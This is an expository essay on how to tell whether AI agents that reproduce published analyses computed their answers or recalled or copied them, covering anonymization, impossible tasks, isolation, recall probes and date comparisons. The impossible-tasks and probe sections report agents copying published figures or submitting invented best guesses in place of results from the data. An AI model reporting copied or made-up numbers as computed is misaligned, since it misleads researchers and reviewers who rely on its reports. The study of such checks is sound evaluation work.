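Each agent made 162 attempts, three at each of 54 tasks. After anonymization, Claude Code failed 18 of them, with 16 wrong answers and 2 attempts that produced no result. Codex failed 38, with 11 wrong answers and 27 attempts that produced no result. When the agents did answer, they were right about equally often, 90% of the time for Claude Code and 92% for Codex.

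The 27 failures could still have happened because Codex couldn't recall the answers without the title. When it could see the title, it may have run into the same broken code and given an answer it remembered, so no failure was recorded.

The editing could also have caused the failures. Author names and paper titles turn up in folder names, file names and scripts, and anyone who renames a folder must update every line of code that refers to it. One missed line stops the program. Claude Code is good at repairing such damage and Codex is not, so careless editing would produce many failures for Codex and few for Claude Code, which is the pattern in the data. An agent can also legitimately use a title to understand what the scripts are for.

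Execution failures can't explain 6.8 points of the loss for Codex and 9.9 for Claude Code. Recall may not explain all of that remainder either. When the team prepared SocSci-Repro-Bench, it deleted both names and result files left in the authors' folders. If it did the same for CORE-Bench, some of the earlier correct answers may have come from those files rather than from memory.

A third condition would help to settle this. The tester keeps the edited files unchanged and adds one line that gives the title and authors. If the edits broke the code, Codex will still fail. If it recovers, the added line helped, either by prompting recall or by providing context.

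Thorough anonymization takes a lot of work. For SocSci-Repro-Bench, three research assistants screened every folder by hand. The team then gave Claude Code the original articles and asked it to look for anything they had missed. It found author names in folder paths and links to personal repositories. The agents under test could rarely name the anonymized papers, but they still had the datasets, with their variables and values.

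### Impossible tasks

The ten impossible tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench can expose copying because the published number is the wrong answer to them. For example, one paper studied cheating on surveys in the United States and Germany, but only the German data were deposited. When asked what proportion of respondents cheated on at least one item, the agent should compute 0.236 for the German sample and answer "No Data" for the US sample. An agent that gives the published US figure did not get it from the data.

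Alizadeh and colleagues ran these tasks under three conditions. In the first, the agent had only the anonymized code and data. In the second, it also had the article as a PDF. In the third, it had the PDF and the confirmatory prompt described earlier, which is written as if by the lead researcher and asks for results close to the paper's. The table shows how often the agents correctly answered "No Data".

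| What the agent had | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, paper and confirmatory prompt | 70.0% | 60.0% |

The article uses different baselines to describe the prompt's effect on the two agents. It reports a fall from 100% to 70% for Claude Code, measured from the condition without the paper, and a fall from 90% to 60% for Codex, measured from the condition with it. This makes the prompt seem to affect both agents equally. Measured from the condition with the paper, Claude Code's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 70.0%, or from 19 to 21 correct answers out of 30, so having the paper accounts for its whole fall. The prompt mattered more for Codex, which gave 3 fewer correct answers out of 30 with the paper alone and another 9 fewer when the prompt was added.

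These numbers are small, and three runs of the same task are not independent. An agent that fails one task every time loses 10 points. The difference between 19 and 21 is therefore not meaningful, but a drop from 30 to 19 is hard to explain by chance.

Claude Code copied numbers without any encouragement to do so. The standard instructions required it to answer strictly from the outputs it had reproduced, and the questions offered "No Data" as an answer. A tester could therefore find no leading language in the prompt and still get copied numbers because the PDF was in the folder.

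The same results cast doubt on some of the gains on ordinary tasks. When the agents had the paper, overall accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.5% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 65.4% for Codex. With the confirmatory prompt as well, Codex reached 74.1%, and its failure rate fell from 17.8% to 0.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the pressure to reach a goal made Codex persist through errors it would otherwise have given up on. That is plausible, since the original code does work once repaired. But under the same prompt Codex gave an invented or copied answer to 40% of the questions that had no answer, so it may also have copied some numbers when it couldn't get the code to work, and the overall accuracy score doesn't distinguish copied numbers from computed ones.

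A tester can add impossible tasks to almost any check. In the pain trial, the hospital could delete the column of pain scores at twelve months and ask for the twelve-month effect along with the main one. If the agent reports the published twelve-month figure, its match on the main result is much weaker evidence that it analyzed the data.

### Isolation

Withholding the whole paper is impractical because the agent needs to know what analysis to run. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, solve this by having different systems read the paper and run the analysis. In early versions of their setup, the agents could see the results and often copied them.

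In the final version, a language model reads the full article and writes a description of the methods that covers the research question, the country and period, the data and the steps for cleaning them. For each results table, it lists the rows, columns and regression formulas. The model has instructions to leave out all results and conclusions, and the team checks the table descriptions for numerals. A separate step extracts the published numbers into a grid and makes a copy with every cell blank and the stars that mark statistical significance removed. Another step selects the data files, in the least processed version available.

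The agent that does the analysis receives only the description, the blank tables and the data. It writes a Python program for each table to fill in the cells, and software compares the results with the published values. For the pain trial, the agent would learn that the authors regressed the change in pain on treatment, adjusting for blood pressure at enrolment, and would see an empty cell where the article has 0.18.

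Kohler and colleagues applied this to 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication, a network that checks published social science, had classified as fully reproducible. None of the original analyses was in Python, so an agent could not just write out remembered code. They tested seven combinations of language model and agent software, including Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and several setups with GPT-5.4. The agents got the sign of the coefficient right in 78% to 91% of cases, compared with 68% for guessing "positive" every time. The share of coefficients that fell inside the 95% confidence interval around the published value ranged from just over half in the worst combination to more than 80% in the best. The best combinations also reproduced more than a fifth of the tables almost exactly, with an average error within 2%. The figures for signs and intervals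 leave out coefficients that the agents never produced, about 18% of the total.

The confidence interval is a loose standard for small studies. If the effect in the pain trial has a standard error of 0.10, the interval around 0.18 runs from −0.02 to 0.38, the same range as the earlier ±0.20 tolerance. The sign test is looser still. The exact tables are better evidence, since a wrong analysis would rarely reproduce a whole table to within 2%.

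Isolation also has a drawback, because an honest agent can match the published result only if the description it gets is complete, and published methods often aren't. When Kohler and colleagues traced the discrepancies to their causes, the largest share came from papers that had described their own code incompletely or wrongly. One article didn't say which number in the data stood for Democrats. Claude Code assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in a program called OpenCode correctly assumed 200. The model that writes the description can also leave something out. Both problems lower s, the chance that a sound analysis matches, so a mismatch is weaker evidence against the agent.

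The barrier is not perfect. The paper and the original code stayed on the same machine, in folders the agents were not allowed to open, and the team had to search the logs for violations and rerun any analysis where it found a leak. The description also includes the research question, country and period, which may be enough for a model to recognise a well-known study. When the team ran 20 of the papers three times, table grades were mostly stable, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. This is mild evidence that the agents computed the coefficients, because an agent recalling a coefficient would tend to give the same one each time.

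### Designs that supply the paper

Other test designs leave the article with the agent. According to Kohler and colleagues, one version of the benchmark ReplicatorBench withholds the original analysis code but still gives agents the complete PDF and the extracted results. REPRO-Bench, another social science benchmark, also supplies the PDF, but with better reason, because its agents must know a paper's major findings to judge whether they hold up. A journal that wants such an audit can still get most of the benefit of isolation by having one agent compute the numbers without the article and a separate program or person compare them with the printed ones.

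Holtdirk and colleagues relied on instructions, telling the agent not to copy any statistic from the article and to submit only values from code that it had run. The match rate at ±0.05 was 24% with the full article, 24% without its methods sections and 22% with the abstract alone. At ±0.20 the rates were 50%, 52% and 46%. There was no statistical evidence of a difference between the conditions (p = 0.67).

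They suggest that the agent is guided mainly by the claim and the structure of the dataset, and that extra detail about methods changes little once it finds a plausible way to connect the two. This may be right about methods, but none of the three conditions hid the results. Removing the methods sections leaves the results section in place, and an abstract usually states the main finding, sometimes with its size. The comparison therefore can't show whether agents use a published number when they see one. A model that remembered the studies could also perform about equally well in all three conditions, because the abstract identifies the study as well as the full article does.

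The low scores are more informative than the lack of a difference. The full article contained the published test statistic. If the agent had copied it in every run, the conversion to Cohen's d would have reproduced the published effect almost every time, and the match rate would have been far above 24%. Copying in every run must therefore have been uncommon. Copying in one run out of five could have gone unnoticed, since it would only have pulled the average towards the published value. In the 11 studies without a valid estimate, the agent could have taken a statistic from the article but either failed to or didn't try.

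Claude's match rates also suggest that it computed its answers instead of copying them from the articles. Of the 169 studies with valid estimates, human researchers had also reanalysed 82, most of which had the original data. Claude matched the published result in 40% of these, or 33 studies. It matched 24% of all 169, so it can have matched only 7 or 8 of the other 87, about 9%. Many of those 87 had only data from a replication, so a correct analysis would often miss the published number. An agent that copied from the article would have matched equally often in both groups, although other differences between the groups may also explain some of the gap.

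Holtdirk and colleagues found match rates of 24% with a favourable prompt, 28% with a sceptical one and 24% with neutral instructions. This doesn't contradict Codex doing worse with the confirmatory prompt on the impossible tasks, because that prompt asked for results close to the paper's, whereas the favourable and sceptical prompts only expressed an attitude towards the claim. Holtdirk and colleagues also had no impossible tasks in their experiment, which is where Alizadeh and colleagues saw copying most clearly.

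### What remains in the model

Hiding the paper does not remove what the model learned in training. Masking leaves the title, isolation leaves the research question, and anonymization leaves the data. Any of these can be enough for the model to recall the published result. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, restored missing labels in the Iris dataset from the rows alone.

Even when the published result is hidden, a match could be nearly worthless for a famous study, because the agent may remember the answer. If the hospital gives its agent only the trial data and a blank table, and the agent returns the published value of 0.18, it can't have copied the number from the article, but it may remember it from the forty articles that cite the trial.

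## Asking what the model already knows

The simplest way to find out whether a model remembers the 0.18 is a recall probe, which means asking for the number without giving the model any data or code to run. A model that answers 0.18 must have remembered the number or guessed it. Research teams have used recall probes to ask for published results. They have also asked models to recite a dataset or name a paper, which shows whether a model is familiar with a study but not whether it knows the result.

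### Probes that force a guess

Ye and colleagues added such a probe to ReplicationBench after experts reading the agents' logs found that some agents had submitted invented "best-guess" answers. The researchers removed the code-running tools and had each model submit its best guess for every task. They sampled ten sets of answers per paper, both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table compares the share of matching guesses with the scores from the ordinary runs with code.

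| Model | Score with code | Guesses that matched, without thinking | Guesses that matched, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19% | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 7.1% | 8.0% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern in their setup, though they warn that these rates are not a strict upper limit. Their conclusion seems fair for GPT-5, whose blind guesses match about a tenth as often as its ordinary answers, but less so for o3 and o4-mini, whose blind guesses match about half as often. So although the ordinary scores of o3 and GPT-5 are only two points apart, a match from GPT-5 is much better evidence that the agent did an analysis.

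Subtracting one column from another would overcorrect. In the ordinary runs, an agent could give up on a task, and o4-mini completed only 61% of tasks, so it probably guessed less often than in the probe. The ordinary instructions also forbade answers that the agent had not computed.

The forced-guess rate can serve as a rough estimate of the chance that an agent matches the published number without a correct analysis, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. It is rough because a slightly wrong analysis may land closer to the published number than a blind guess does. If a correct analysis matched 95% of the time, a match would be about 11 times as likely with a correct analysis as without one for o3, and about 53 times as likely for GPT-5.

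These factors are averages, and memory may be concentrated in a few tasks. An 8% rate could mean that o3 has a one-in-twelve chance on every task, or that it remembers the answers to one task in twelve and to none of the others. In the second case, a match on a remembered task is no evidence that o3 can do the analysis, and a match on any other task is much stronger evidence than the average suggests. Ten attempts at each task are enough to tell these cases apart roughly, if the tester looks at the results task by task. A task that the model matches ten times out of ten without code should not count towards its score.

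The rates are also low partly because some ReplicationBench tasks require several related numbers, such as an estimate and both ends of its interval, and the agent gets credit only if all of them are right. A single effect size is much easier to guess. For the pain trial, an informed guess of 0.2 would count as a match at a tolerance of ±0.02.

A tester can check whether the model is guessing by also asking about an invented trial of a similar drug. If the model answers 0.2 for both trials, its answer for the real one was probably a guess about painkillers in general. An answer of exactly 0.18 for the real trial, together with the correct number of patients, is hard to explain without memory.

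### A probe that forbids guessing

Holtdirk and colleagues instead told the model not to guess. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the reference and the claim under test for each of their 180 papers, without the data, and asked whether it knew the paper. If it did, it had to give the finding, the direction of the effect, the main test statistic with its degrees of freedom and sample size, and its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. It could write "unknown" in any field. The team would flag a study as potentially contaminated if the recalled effect was within 0.05 of the published one in Cohen's d.

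Claude reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers. None of the effect sizes it recalled fell within ±0.05, or even ±0.20, of the published value. The team therefore flagged no studies and had none to exclude from the 24% match rate.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Blind guesses would often land within ±0.20. If each of the 14 had a 40% chance of doing so, as in the earlier example of a wide tolerance, all 14 would miss less than one time in a thousand. More likely, Claude gave no usable number for most of the 14. The prompt could explain this, because it has a field for a z, t, F, chi-squared or r statistic but none for an effect size. A model that remembered from an abstract that patients improved by 0.18 standard deviations, but not the t-value in the results section, could put the 0.18 only in the free-text summary of the finding. If the team scored only the structured fields, it would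 have missed the number most likely to be used in a reproduction check.

Holtdirk and colleagues also report a memory test for only one model, Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 matched more studies at ±0.05 (34% and 31%). Memory could be one reason for their higher rates, but there is no particular evidence for this.

The probe also doesn't cover the study's other headline figure, that Claude reached the same qualitative conclusion as the paper in 80% of cases. An agent could match the paper's conclusion without remembering it, because its instructions stated the claim and "same conclusion as original study" was one of the three conclusions it could submit. An agent that always chose that option would score 100% without opening the data. The 80% is still useful because it shows that the agent often concluded something else, but a high score on this measure is not evidence of correct analysis.

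Requiring the model to guess can overstate what it remembers, since a guess may match the published result by luck. Telling it not to guess can have the opposite effect, because it may leave out a number that it partly remembers and might still produce during an analysis. Both prompts are easy to run because neither needs data or code.

### A remembered answer that the agent did not simply repeat

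When a probe finds memory, the tester still has to ask whether the agent used it. The clearest case comes from Haklay and colleagues, whose agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and worked out what the parts of small language models do. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, human researchers had sorted 18 of the small model's attention heads, components that move information from one word to another, into six groups by function. One group, the "name movers", copies the correct name to the end of the sentence.

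Claude could recite this published analysis when asked, but its explanations during its own analysis mostly avoided the published terms. In one case, a version of the system that received all the experimental results at once said that head 9 of layer 9 followed a "name mover" pattern, which is the researchers' term.

GPT-5 graded the results by matching each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions, and it also showed signs of remembering the analysis. A grader that has memorized what a head does might match a vague explanation to the right description, especially if the explanation mentions the head's position. This risk arises only when a language model has to judge written findings. In the pain trial, ordinary software can compare the agent's number with 0.18. When a language model is the grader, the tester can reduce the risk by removing anything that identifies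 the component from the explanation before grading.

Claude guessed a similar explanation without running experiments, but on a different task, in which sentences describe objects placed in boxes and are followed by a question about what a particular box contains.

To test how much the agent depended on its experiments, the team shuffled each tool's output and mixed the shuffled version with the original, from 0% to 100% shuffled, before Claude saw it. They ran each mixture three times. An agent reciting from memory should do about equally well whatever the experiments show. Performance barely changed at moderate levels of shuffling but fell substantially once the shuffled share passed 70%.

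So Claude did rely on the evidence, at least when it was badly corrupted. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled the gaps in mildly corrupted results from memory, or the original pattern may still have been visible through the noise. Haklay and colleagues mention both explanations, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The agent also disagreed with some published findings, so it wasn't only repeating them. In a different small model, Pythia-160M, earlier researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", one that attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, and when the team checked 150 other texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Counting every mismatch with a published result as a failure will therefore sometimes penalise an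 agent for following the evidence. This example isn't evidence that the agent overruled its memory, because Claude may not have remembered the label.

A recall probe measures whether the model can produce the published answer. In the likelihood ratio, r is the chance that an agent with a wrong analysis reports that answer, which can be much lower than the chance that the model recalls it when asked. Claude knew this published analysis in detail and still reproduced it imperfectly. A positive probe is therefore a reason to distrust a match, but it doesn't show how the agent reached the answer.

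### Tests for memorized tables

A model that can't recall the 0.18 may still have memorized the data behind it. Bordt and colleagues designed four tests for such memorization and ran them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each test relies on details that can't be worked out from general knowledge, such as which flower comes next in a particular file.

1. In the header test, the tester shows the model the first few rows of the CSV file and asks for the rows that follow.
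2. In the row completion test, the tester takes several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and asks for the next one. Every value must be correct.
3. In the feature completion test, the tester picks a column in which almost every value is unique, such as names or numbers with many decimal places. The model sees the rest of a row and must fill in that value.
4. In the first-token test, the tester again shows consecutive rows from a random place but scores only the first token of the next row. If the rows are in random order, the model has to beat someone who always gives the most common first token. If the file is sorted, it has to beat a classifier that predicts the token from the preceding rows.

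A chat model may not treat the prompt as a request to continue a file exactly. The team therefore included worked examples from other datasets, which showed the format without revealing anything about the table under test.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all seven well-known public tables. They failed it on a credit dataset that requires a data usage agreement, a table released in 2022 and a set of pneumonia records that had never been on the internet. They largely passed the row and feature tests on Iris, the wine table, Titanic and the Pima diabetes data. On Adult and a table of Californian house prices, both models could reproduce the opening rows but could not complete rows from elsewhere in the file, probably because tutorials often print a table's first few rows and rarely any others.

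The models had not memorized the rows of the housing table, but when the team had them generate 1,000 invented rows, the correlations between columns were very close to those in the real data. An agent asked to reproduce one of those correlations could get close without opening the file.

### Newer models and a multiple-choice alternative

*When Large Language Models Know the Table* applied the same four tests to six newer models, most of them small with freely available weights. On Adult, none of the models completed a single row, missing value or first token correctly. On Titanic, no model completed more than 12 of 250 rows. On Iris, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows and Llama-8B only 5. The paper concludes that verbatim memorization is a coarse and unreliable proxy for contamination.

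Part of this is less surprising than the paper suggests. GPT-4 had also failed the row test on Adult, and a model with 7 or 8 billion weights has much less room to store tables. But some of the results are hard to explain by memory. Among the Qwen models, the 7B model completed 109 Iris rows, the 14B model completed one, and the 32B model completed 182. A prompt that happened to work with two of the models and fail with the third would produce this pattern.

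The first-token results look like an error. The paper describes this test as the row test scored only on the first token, so a model that gets 182 whole rows right must also get at least 182 first tokens right. But the paper reports 0 out of 250 for every model on Iris. At least one of these tests must have been run, scored or reported incorrectly, which makes the zeros on Adult less convincing too. In general, when a probe requires exact output, a mistake in the test looks the same as a model with no memory.

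The paper's alternative is a multiple-choice quiz, which avoids the problem of exact output. In half of the questions, the model sees a real row with about a fifth of its columns hidden and picks the missing values from five options. In the other half, it picks the one genuine row out of five. The questions favour rows with unusual combinations of values, which are harder to guess. Each question comes in four versions:

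- the original table
- a table with each column resampled separately, which keeps common values common but breaks up the rows
- a table in which every value in a column is exchanged for another
- a table with the column names and categories replaced by meaningless codes

If a model does well on the original and poorly on the coded version, its success depended on names and values that mean something.

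The paper counts a model as contaminated by a table if it beats random guessing on the original version. By this rule, all six models in the paper's summary had seen Adult and Titanic, and larger models generally gave stronger signals. But a model can beat random guessing without having seen the table. For example, if a census table's hidden column is country of birth and one option is the United States, anyone would choose it. The paper also compares the models with two stronger baselines that use how common each value is, and treats beating them as more serious evidence. Even these baselines don't account for ordinary knowledge about how columns are related, such as first-class passengers paying higher fares.

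The coded version doesn't settle this either. It removes the cues that might trigger memory, but also the meanings that a model seeing the table for the first time would reason from. The tester would therefore expect accuracy to drop whether or not the model had relied on memory.

The quiz found no sign of contamination for the Pima diabetes data in any of the models, although GPT-4 had largely memorized that table in 2024. The models are different, so both findings may be right. The paper states that its method can detect contamination but never rule it out.

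If a developer has published a model's training text, a tester can search it for the test data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* did this for Tabula-8B, a model trained on about 4 million tables from the web. The paper searched for distinctive names and identification numbers, and for combinations of values that might appear under different column names. It found that the training tables contained the test examples from a dataset on American women's employment, on which Tabula-8B had 99.6% accuracy. The usual way of removing duplicates compares rows and can miss a copy whose columns have been renamed.

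The search also covered general associations that would solve a task without the original records, such as which date falls on which day of the week. Similarly, in the pain trial, a model might never have seen the data file but have read that the authors excluded eleven patients, and that would be enough to influence its analysis.

Few testers can search the training text for a study, because the developers of the models that hospitals and journals are likely to use don't publish that text. Finding the study there would show only that the model could have learned it, so testers would still have to probe the model to find out whether it remembers the study.

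### Naming the paper

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether the agents recognized the papers themselves by asking them to identify the anonymized studies in SocSci-Repro-Bench. They checked four identifying fields for each study. Claude Code got all four right for 6 of 54 papers (11.1%), and Codex for none.

Recognizing six papers can't explain most of Claude Code's 93.4% accuracy. Even if it had recalled every answer from those six, it would still have had to get the answers for the other 48 another way, most likely by running the code it received.

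This test is strict because it requires all four fields. An agent that connected a dataset with the right finding but got one publication detail wrong would count as not recognising it. People often remember a result without remembering where they read it, and a language model might do the same. A model that has learned "0.18" from forty citing articles may have seen the number far more often than the trial's full reference.

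### Why a low score is only a lower bound

A probe can miss what a model knows because the answer depends on the prompt. GPT-4 answered Bordt and colleagues that it didn't know the column names of the credit dataset because it had never seen the data, but with a better prompt, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the names. A model's report that it doesn't know a study is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't. The probe by Holtdirk and colleagues relied on such reports, since Claude first had to state whether it knew the paper.

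The data can also prompt a model to recall details that a description of the study doesn't, as the Iris rows did for Claude Opus 4.6. A tester can reduce this problem by adding the column names and the first few rows to the question, which gives the model some of the same cues but not enough data to estimate the effect.

Asking once is not enough either, because a model's answers vary. Suppose the hospital asks for the pain trial's result 20 times and never gets a match. A true match rate of 14% would still produce that outcome about one time in twenty. At that rate, a match in the real check would favour a correct analysis by a factor of about 7, rather than the 19 the hospital would calculate if it assumed no memory. Asking more times without a match would lower the highest rate the hospital has to allow for, but only for the question that the tester asked.

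Results for one model are also weak evidence about another. Qwen-32B remembered the Iris dataset, but Llama-8B hardly did. The newest model any of these teams probed is Claude Opus 4.7. A tester has to run the probe on the exact model that will do the analysis and repeat it after every update.

Finally, a model may have forgotten a study's result but still analyse the data better because it has read the study, and a probe for numbers can't detect this. Holtdirk and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing studies whose original code was public with studies whose code was not, since a model is more likely to have seen public code. The results were similar, which is mildly reassuring about code. But a model can also learn the authors' choices from an article's methods section, and all 180 studies came out before the training cutoffs of the models in the experiment.

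## Comparing results from before and after the model's training

A model can't have learned a result that first appeared after its training cutoff. If recall explains an agent's success, the agent should score higher on papers from before the cutoff than on later ones. Testers can check this without new experiments by sorting the scores they already have by publication date.

### The comparison in SocSci-Repro-Bench

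Alizadeh and colleagues sorted the 54 papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench this way. The paper counts below come from the dates in their list, with papers from the cutoff month counted as before the cutoff.

| Agent | Cutoff | Papers before | Papers after | Tasks correct before | Tasks correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | April 2025 | 46 | 8 | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Codex | May 2024 | 31 | 23 | 62.9% | 62.5% |

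Neither agent did noticeably better on the earlier papers. Codex failed to produce a result on 18.2% of tasks in each period. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that contamination is unlikely to explain the agents' performance, though they say they can't fully rule out other explanations.

Codex's accuracy over all tasks was 62.1%, lower than its accuracy in either period. That can't happen if the two periods together cover every task, so the comparison must have left out some tasks or averaged the results differently. The discrepancy is too small to matter unless the omitted tasks come mostly from one side of the cutoff.

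A bigger limitation is that recall can raise a score only on tasks the agent would otherwise get wrong. Suppose Claude Code could get its 93% from its own analysis alone, and that when this analysis failed, it reported a remembered answer half the time. Its accuracy on the earlier papers would rise by only 3.5 points. The same behavior would add about 19 points for Codex, whose own analysis fails more often.

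The score on later papers may be the most informative number in the table. If the dates are right, 96.2% estimates how well Claude Code does when it can't remember the answer, and a tester can use it without comparing it to the earlier score. But it is based on only eight papers, all of which came with their code.

### How large a gap the samples could detect

The 221 tasks make the sample look larger than it is. Tasks from the same paper share code and data, so an agent that can't get the code to run tends to miss all of them. It is safer to treat each paper as a single pass or fail, with a pass only if every task is right, which gives Codex its 35.8%. With 31 papers on one side of the cutoff and 23 on the other, the standard error of the difference between the two pass rates (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce) is

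√(0.358 × 0.642 × (1/31 + 1/23)) = 0.13

or 13 percentage points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 37 points. Codex would have had to pass about 50% of the earlier papers and 13% of the later ones for the comparison to detect the difference reliably.

For Claude Code, with a pass rate of 78.0% and only eight later papers, the standard error is 16 points and the smallest detectable gap is 44 points. Its pass rate would have had to drop from about 84% on the earlier papers to 40% on the later ones for the comparison to detect a difference. These figures are rough because averaging three runs reduces the noise a little and the formula is crude for a group of eight.

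Recall could be common without producing gaps this large. If Codex filled in remembered answers for half the papers it would otherwise fail, its pass rate on earlier papers would rise by about 32 points, which is still less than 37 points. For Claude Code the rise would be 11 points, and the comparison would miss it about nine times out of ten. In the pain trial, an r of 0.5 cut the likelihood ratio for a match from 19 to 1.8, so a flat result like this one can't rule out enough recall to make a match nearly worthless. Detecting a 10-point gap at Codex's pass rate would take about 360 papers on each side.

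### Controlling for difficulty

Newer papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench are probably easier to reproduce because research code breaks as software changes. One of Codex's failures came from a script that used a command since removed from the Python library pandas. This difference in difficulty could cancel out any advantage the model gets from recalling the older papers.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove this problem by comparing tasks of similar difficulty. It tests whether agents can rediscover the findings of recent machine-learning papers. An agent receives a research question, the datasets and the evaluation criteria, but not the experimental design or the conclusion. For example, one task asks how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is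 at the beginning or the end.

A language model scores each agent by splitting the agent's conclusion and the published one into separate claims and matching them. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if most of the agent's claims agree with the paper and together cover most of its findings. The best of the four agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 on the 30 core tasks. Most of the runs date from August 2025, so current agents may do better.

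The team rated each task as easy, medium or hard according to how much planning, control of confounding factors and statistical analysis it needed. It then compared scores before and after each model's cutoff for o4-mini (June 1, 2024) and GPT-5 (September 30, 2024), both running in OpenHands, an open-source agent program.

| Model | Difficulty | Score before cutoff (tasks) | Score after cutoff (tasks) |
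|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

If the agents relied heavily on recall, the earlier tasks should have higher scores in every row, but they do in only three of the six. The two largest gaps, 21 points for GPT-5 on medium tasks and 17 for o4-mini on easy ones, are in the direction recall would produce, but neither is strong evidence. The first is less than two standard errors and shrank to 7 points when the team added ten tasks from other areas of machine learning. The second grew to about 22 points with the added tasks, but it still depends on a few papers.

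Wang and colleagues say their result suggests there is no strong sign of contamination but does not prove that there was none, because cutoff dates are approximate, the contents of the training data are unknown, and the groups are small.

They also argue that their design protects against recall, because even an agent that has seen the paper must write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. But the score depends only on the agent's final conclusions, so an agent that remembered the published pattern could run a poor experiment, report the pattern anyway and still score well.

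The agents' mistakes are better evidence against widespread recall, because an agent repeating the paper from memory would rarely contradict it. Between 76% and 95% of the agents' unmatched claims, depending on the agent, either contradicted the published finding or were unrelated to the question.

### Uncertain dates and old data

Sorting papers by date requires knowing when the model's training text ended and when each result became available. Developers usually give the cutoff as a month, and SocSci-Repro-Bench has three papers from the month of Claude Code's cutoff. Moving them to the other group would change the split from 46 and 8 to 43 and 11. A paper that came out a month before the cutoff has also had little time to collect the press coverage and citing articles that help a model memorize its results. Counting it as one the model could remember makes any effect of recall look smaller.

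Early preprints cause the opposite error, and FIRE-Bench seems to have this problem. For GPT-5, six of the seven easy tasks are classed as published before its cutoff, although at least three of the six papers appeared at conferences after it. FIRE-Bench therefore seems to use preprint dates for that model. For o4-mini, only two of the same seven tasks are classed as earlier than June 2024, although at least four of the papers were online by February of that year. The later group for o4-mini therefore seems to include papers that the model could have read, which would make the comparison understate any effect of recall. Alizadeh and colleagues say they repeated their analysis with preprint dates and found a similar pattern, but they give no figures.

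A new paper may also use old data. SocSci-Repro-Bench includes a paper from January 2025 on trust in scientists in 68 countries and one from October 2025 on science communication in 68 countries. The two papers share several authors and probably use the same survey. The second came out after the training cutoff of Claude Code's model, so it can't be in the training data, but the survey data may be, and so may results from the first paper that resemble those in the second.

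Comparing two models on the same papers would remove differences in difficulty. Fifteen of the SocSci-Repro-Bench papers were published after Codex's training cutoff but no later than Claude Code's. If recall matters, Claude Code's lead over Codex should be larger on those fifteen than on the eight published after both cutoffs. With so few papers, this comparison would again detect only a very large effect, but it would work better on a larger collection.

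### Testing on unpublished results

Testers who use unpublished results don't have to rely on dates, because the model can't have learned the answer and the agent can't find it on the web. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this approach in what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public.

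One paper was about whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was about a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, additional computing power for experiments, and full web access.

The original authors then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1, both of which mean rejection. The agents had done all the programming and run hundreds of experiments without help, but they had abandoned promising ideas after small tests and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex and saw most of the same weaknesses. That agent did find a real dataset to test its detector on, whereas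 the earlier one had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data.

These grades measure open-ended research. The agents had no published figure to match, and the reviewers judged originality, significance and clarity as well as soundness. An agent that can't find a publishable idea may still be able to analyse the pain trial correctly. Kirgis and colleagues also note that current agents reproduce published research far better than agents did two years ago.

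Another weakness of the grading is that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have preferred their own approach. A numerical check would avoid these problems.

A reproduction check can also use unpublished material. Suppose the hospital has just finished analysing its own trial and has not yet announced the result. It could give an agent the data and a description of the method, then compare the agent's estimate with its own. The agent cannot recall the result, so r is 0, although a lucky or informed guess could still match.

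The hospital would have to check that the result hasn't already been revealed, for example in a conference talk, press release or trial registry entry. The data should also be new, because a model may already know the main patterns in a public dataset. An unpublished answer has had less scrutiny than a published one, so the hospital should have a second analyst compute it independently before using it to grade an agent.

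### The short life of an unpublished result

An unpublished result works as a test only until it becomes public. The paper on personality traits came out soon after the shadow evaluations ended. Any agent with web access can now look it up, and models with later training cutoffs may learn it. Testers could still use the result to test an older model without web access, but they mostly want to evaluate new models. They need new questions for each generation of models, so it is hard to tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or easier questions.

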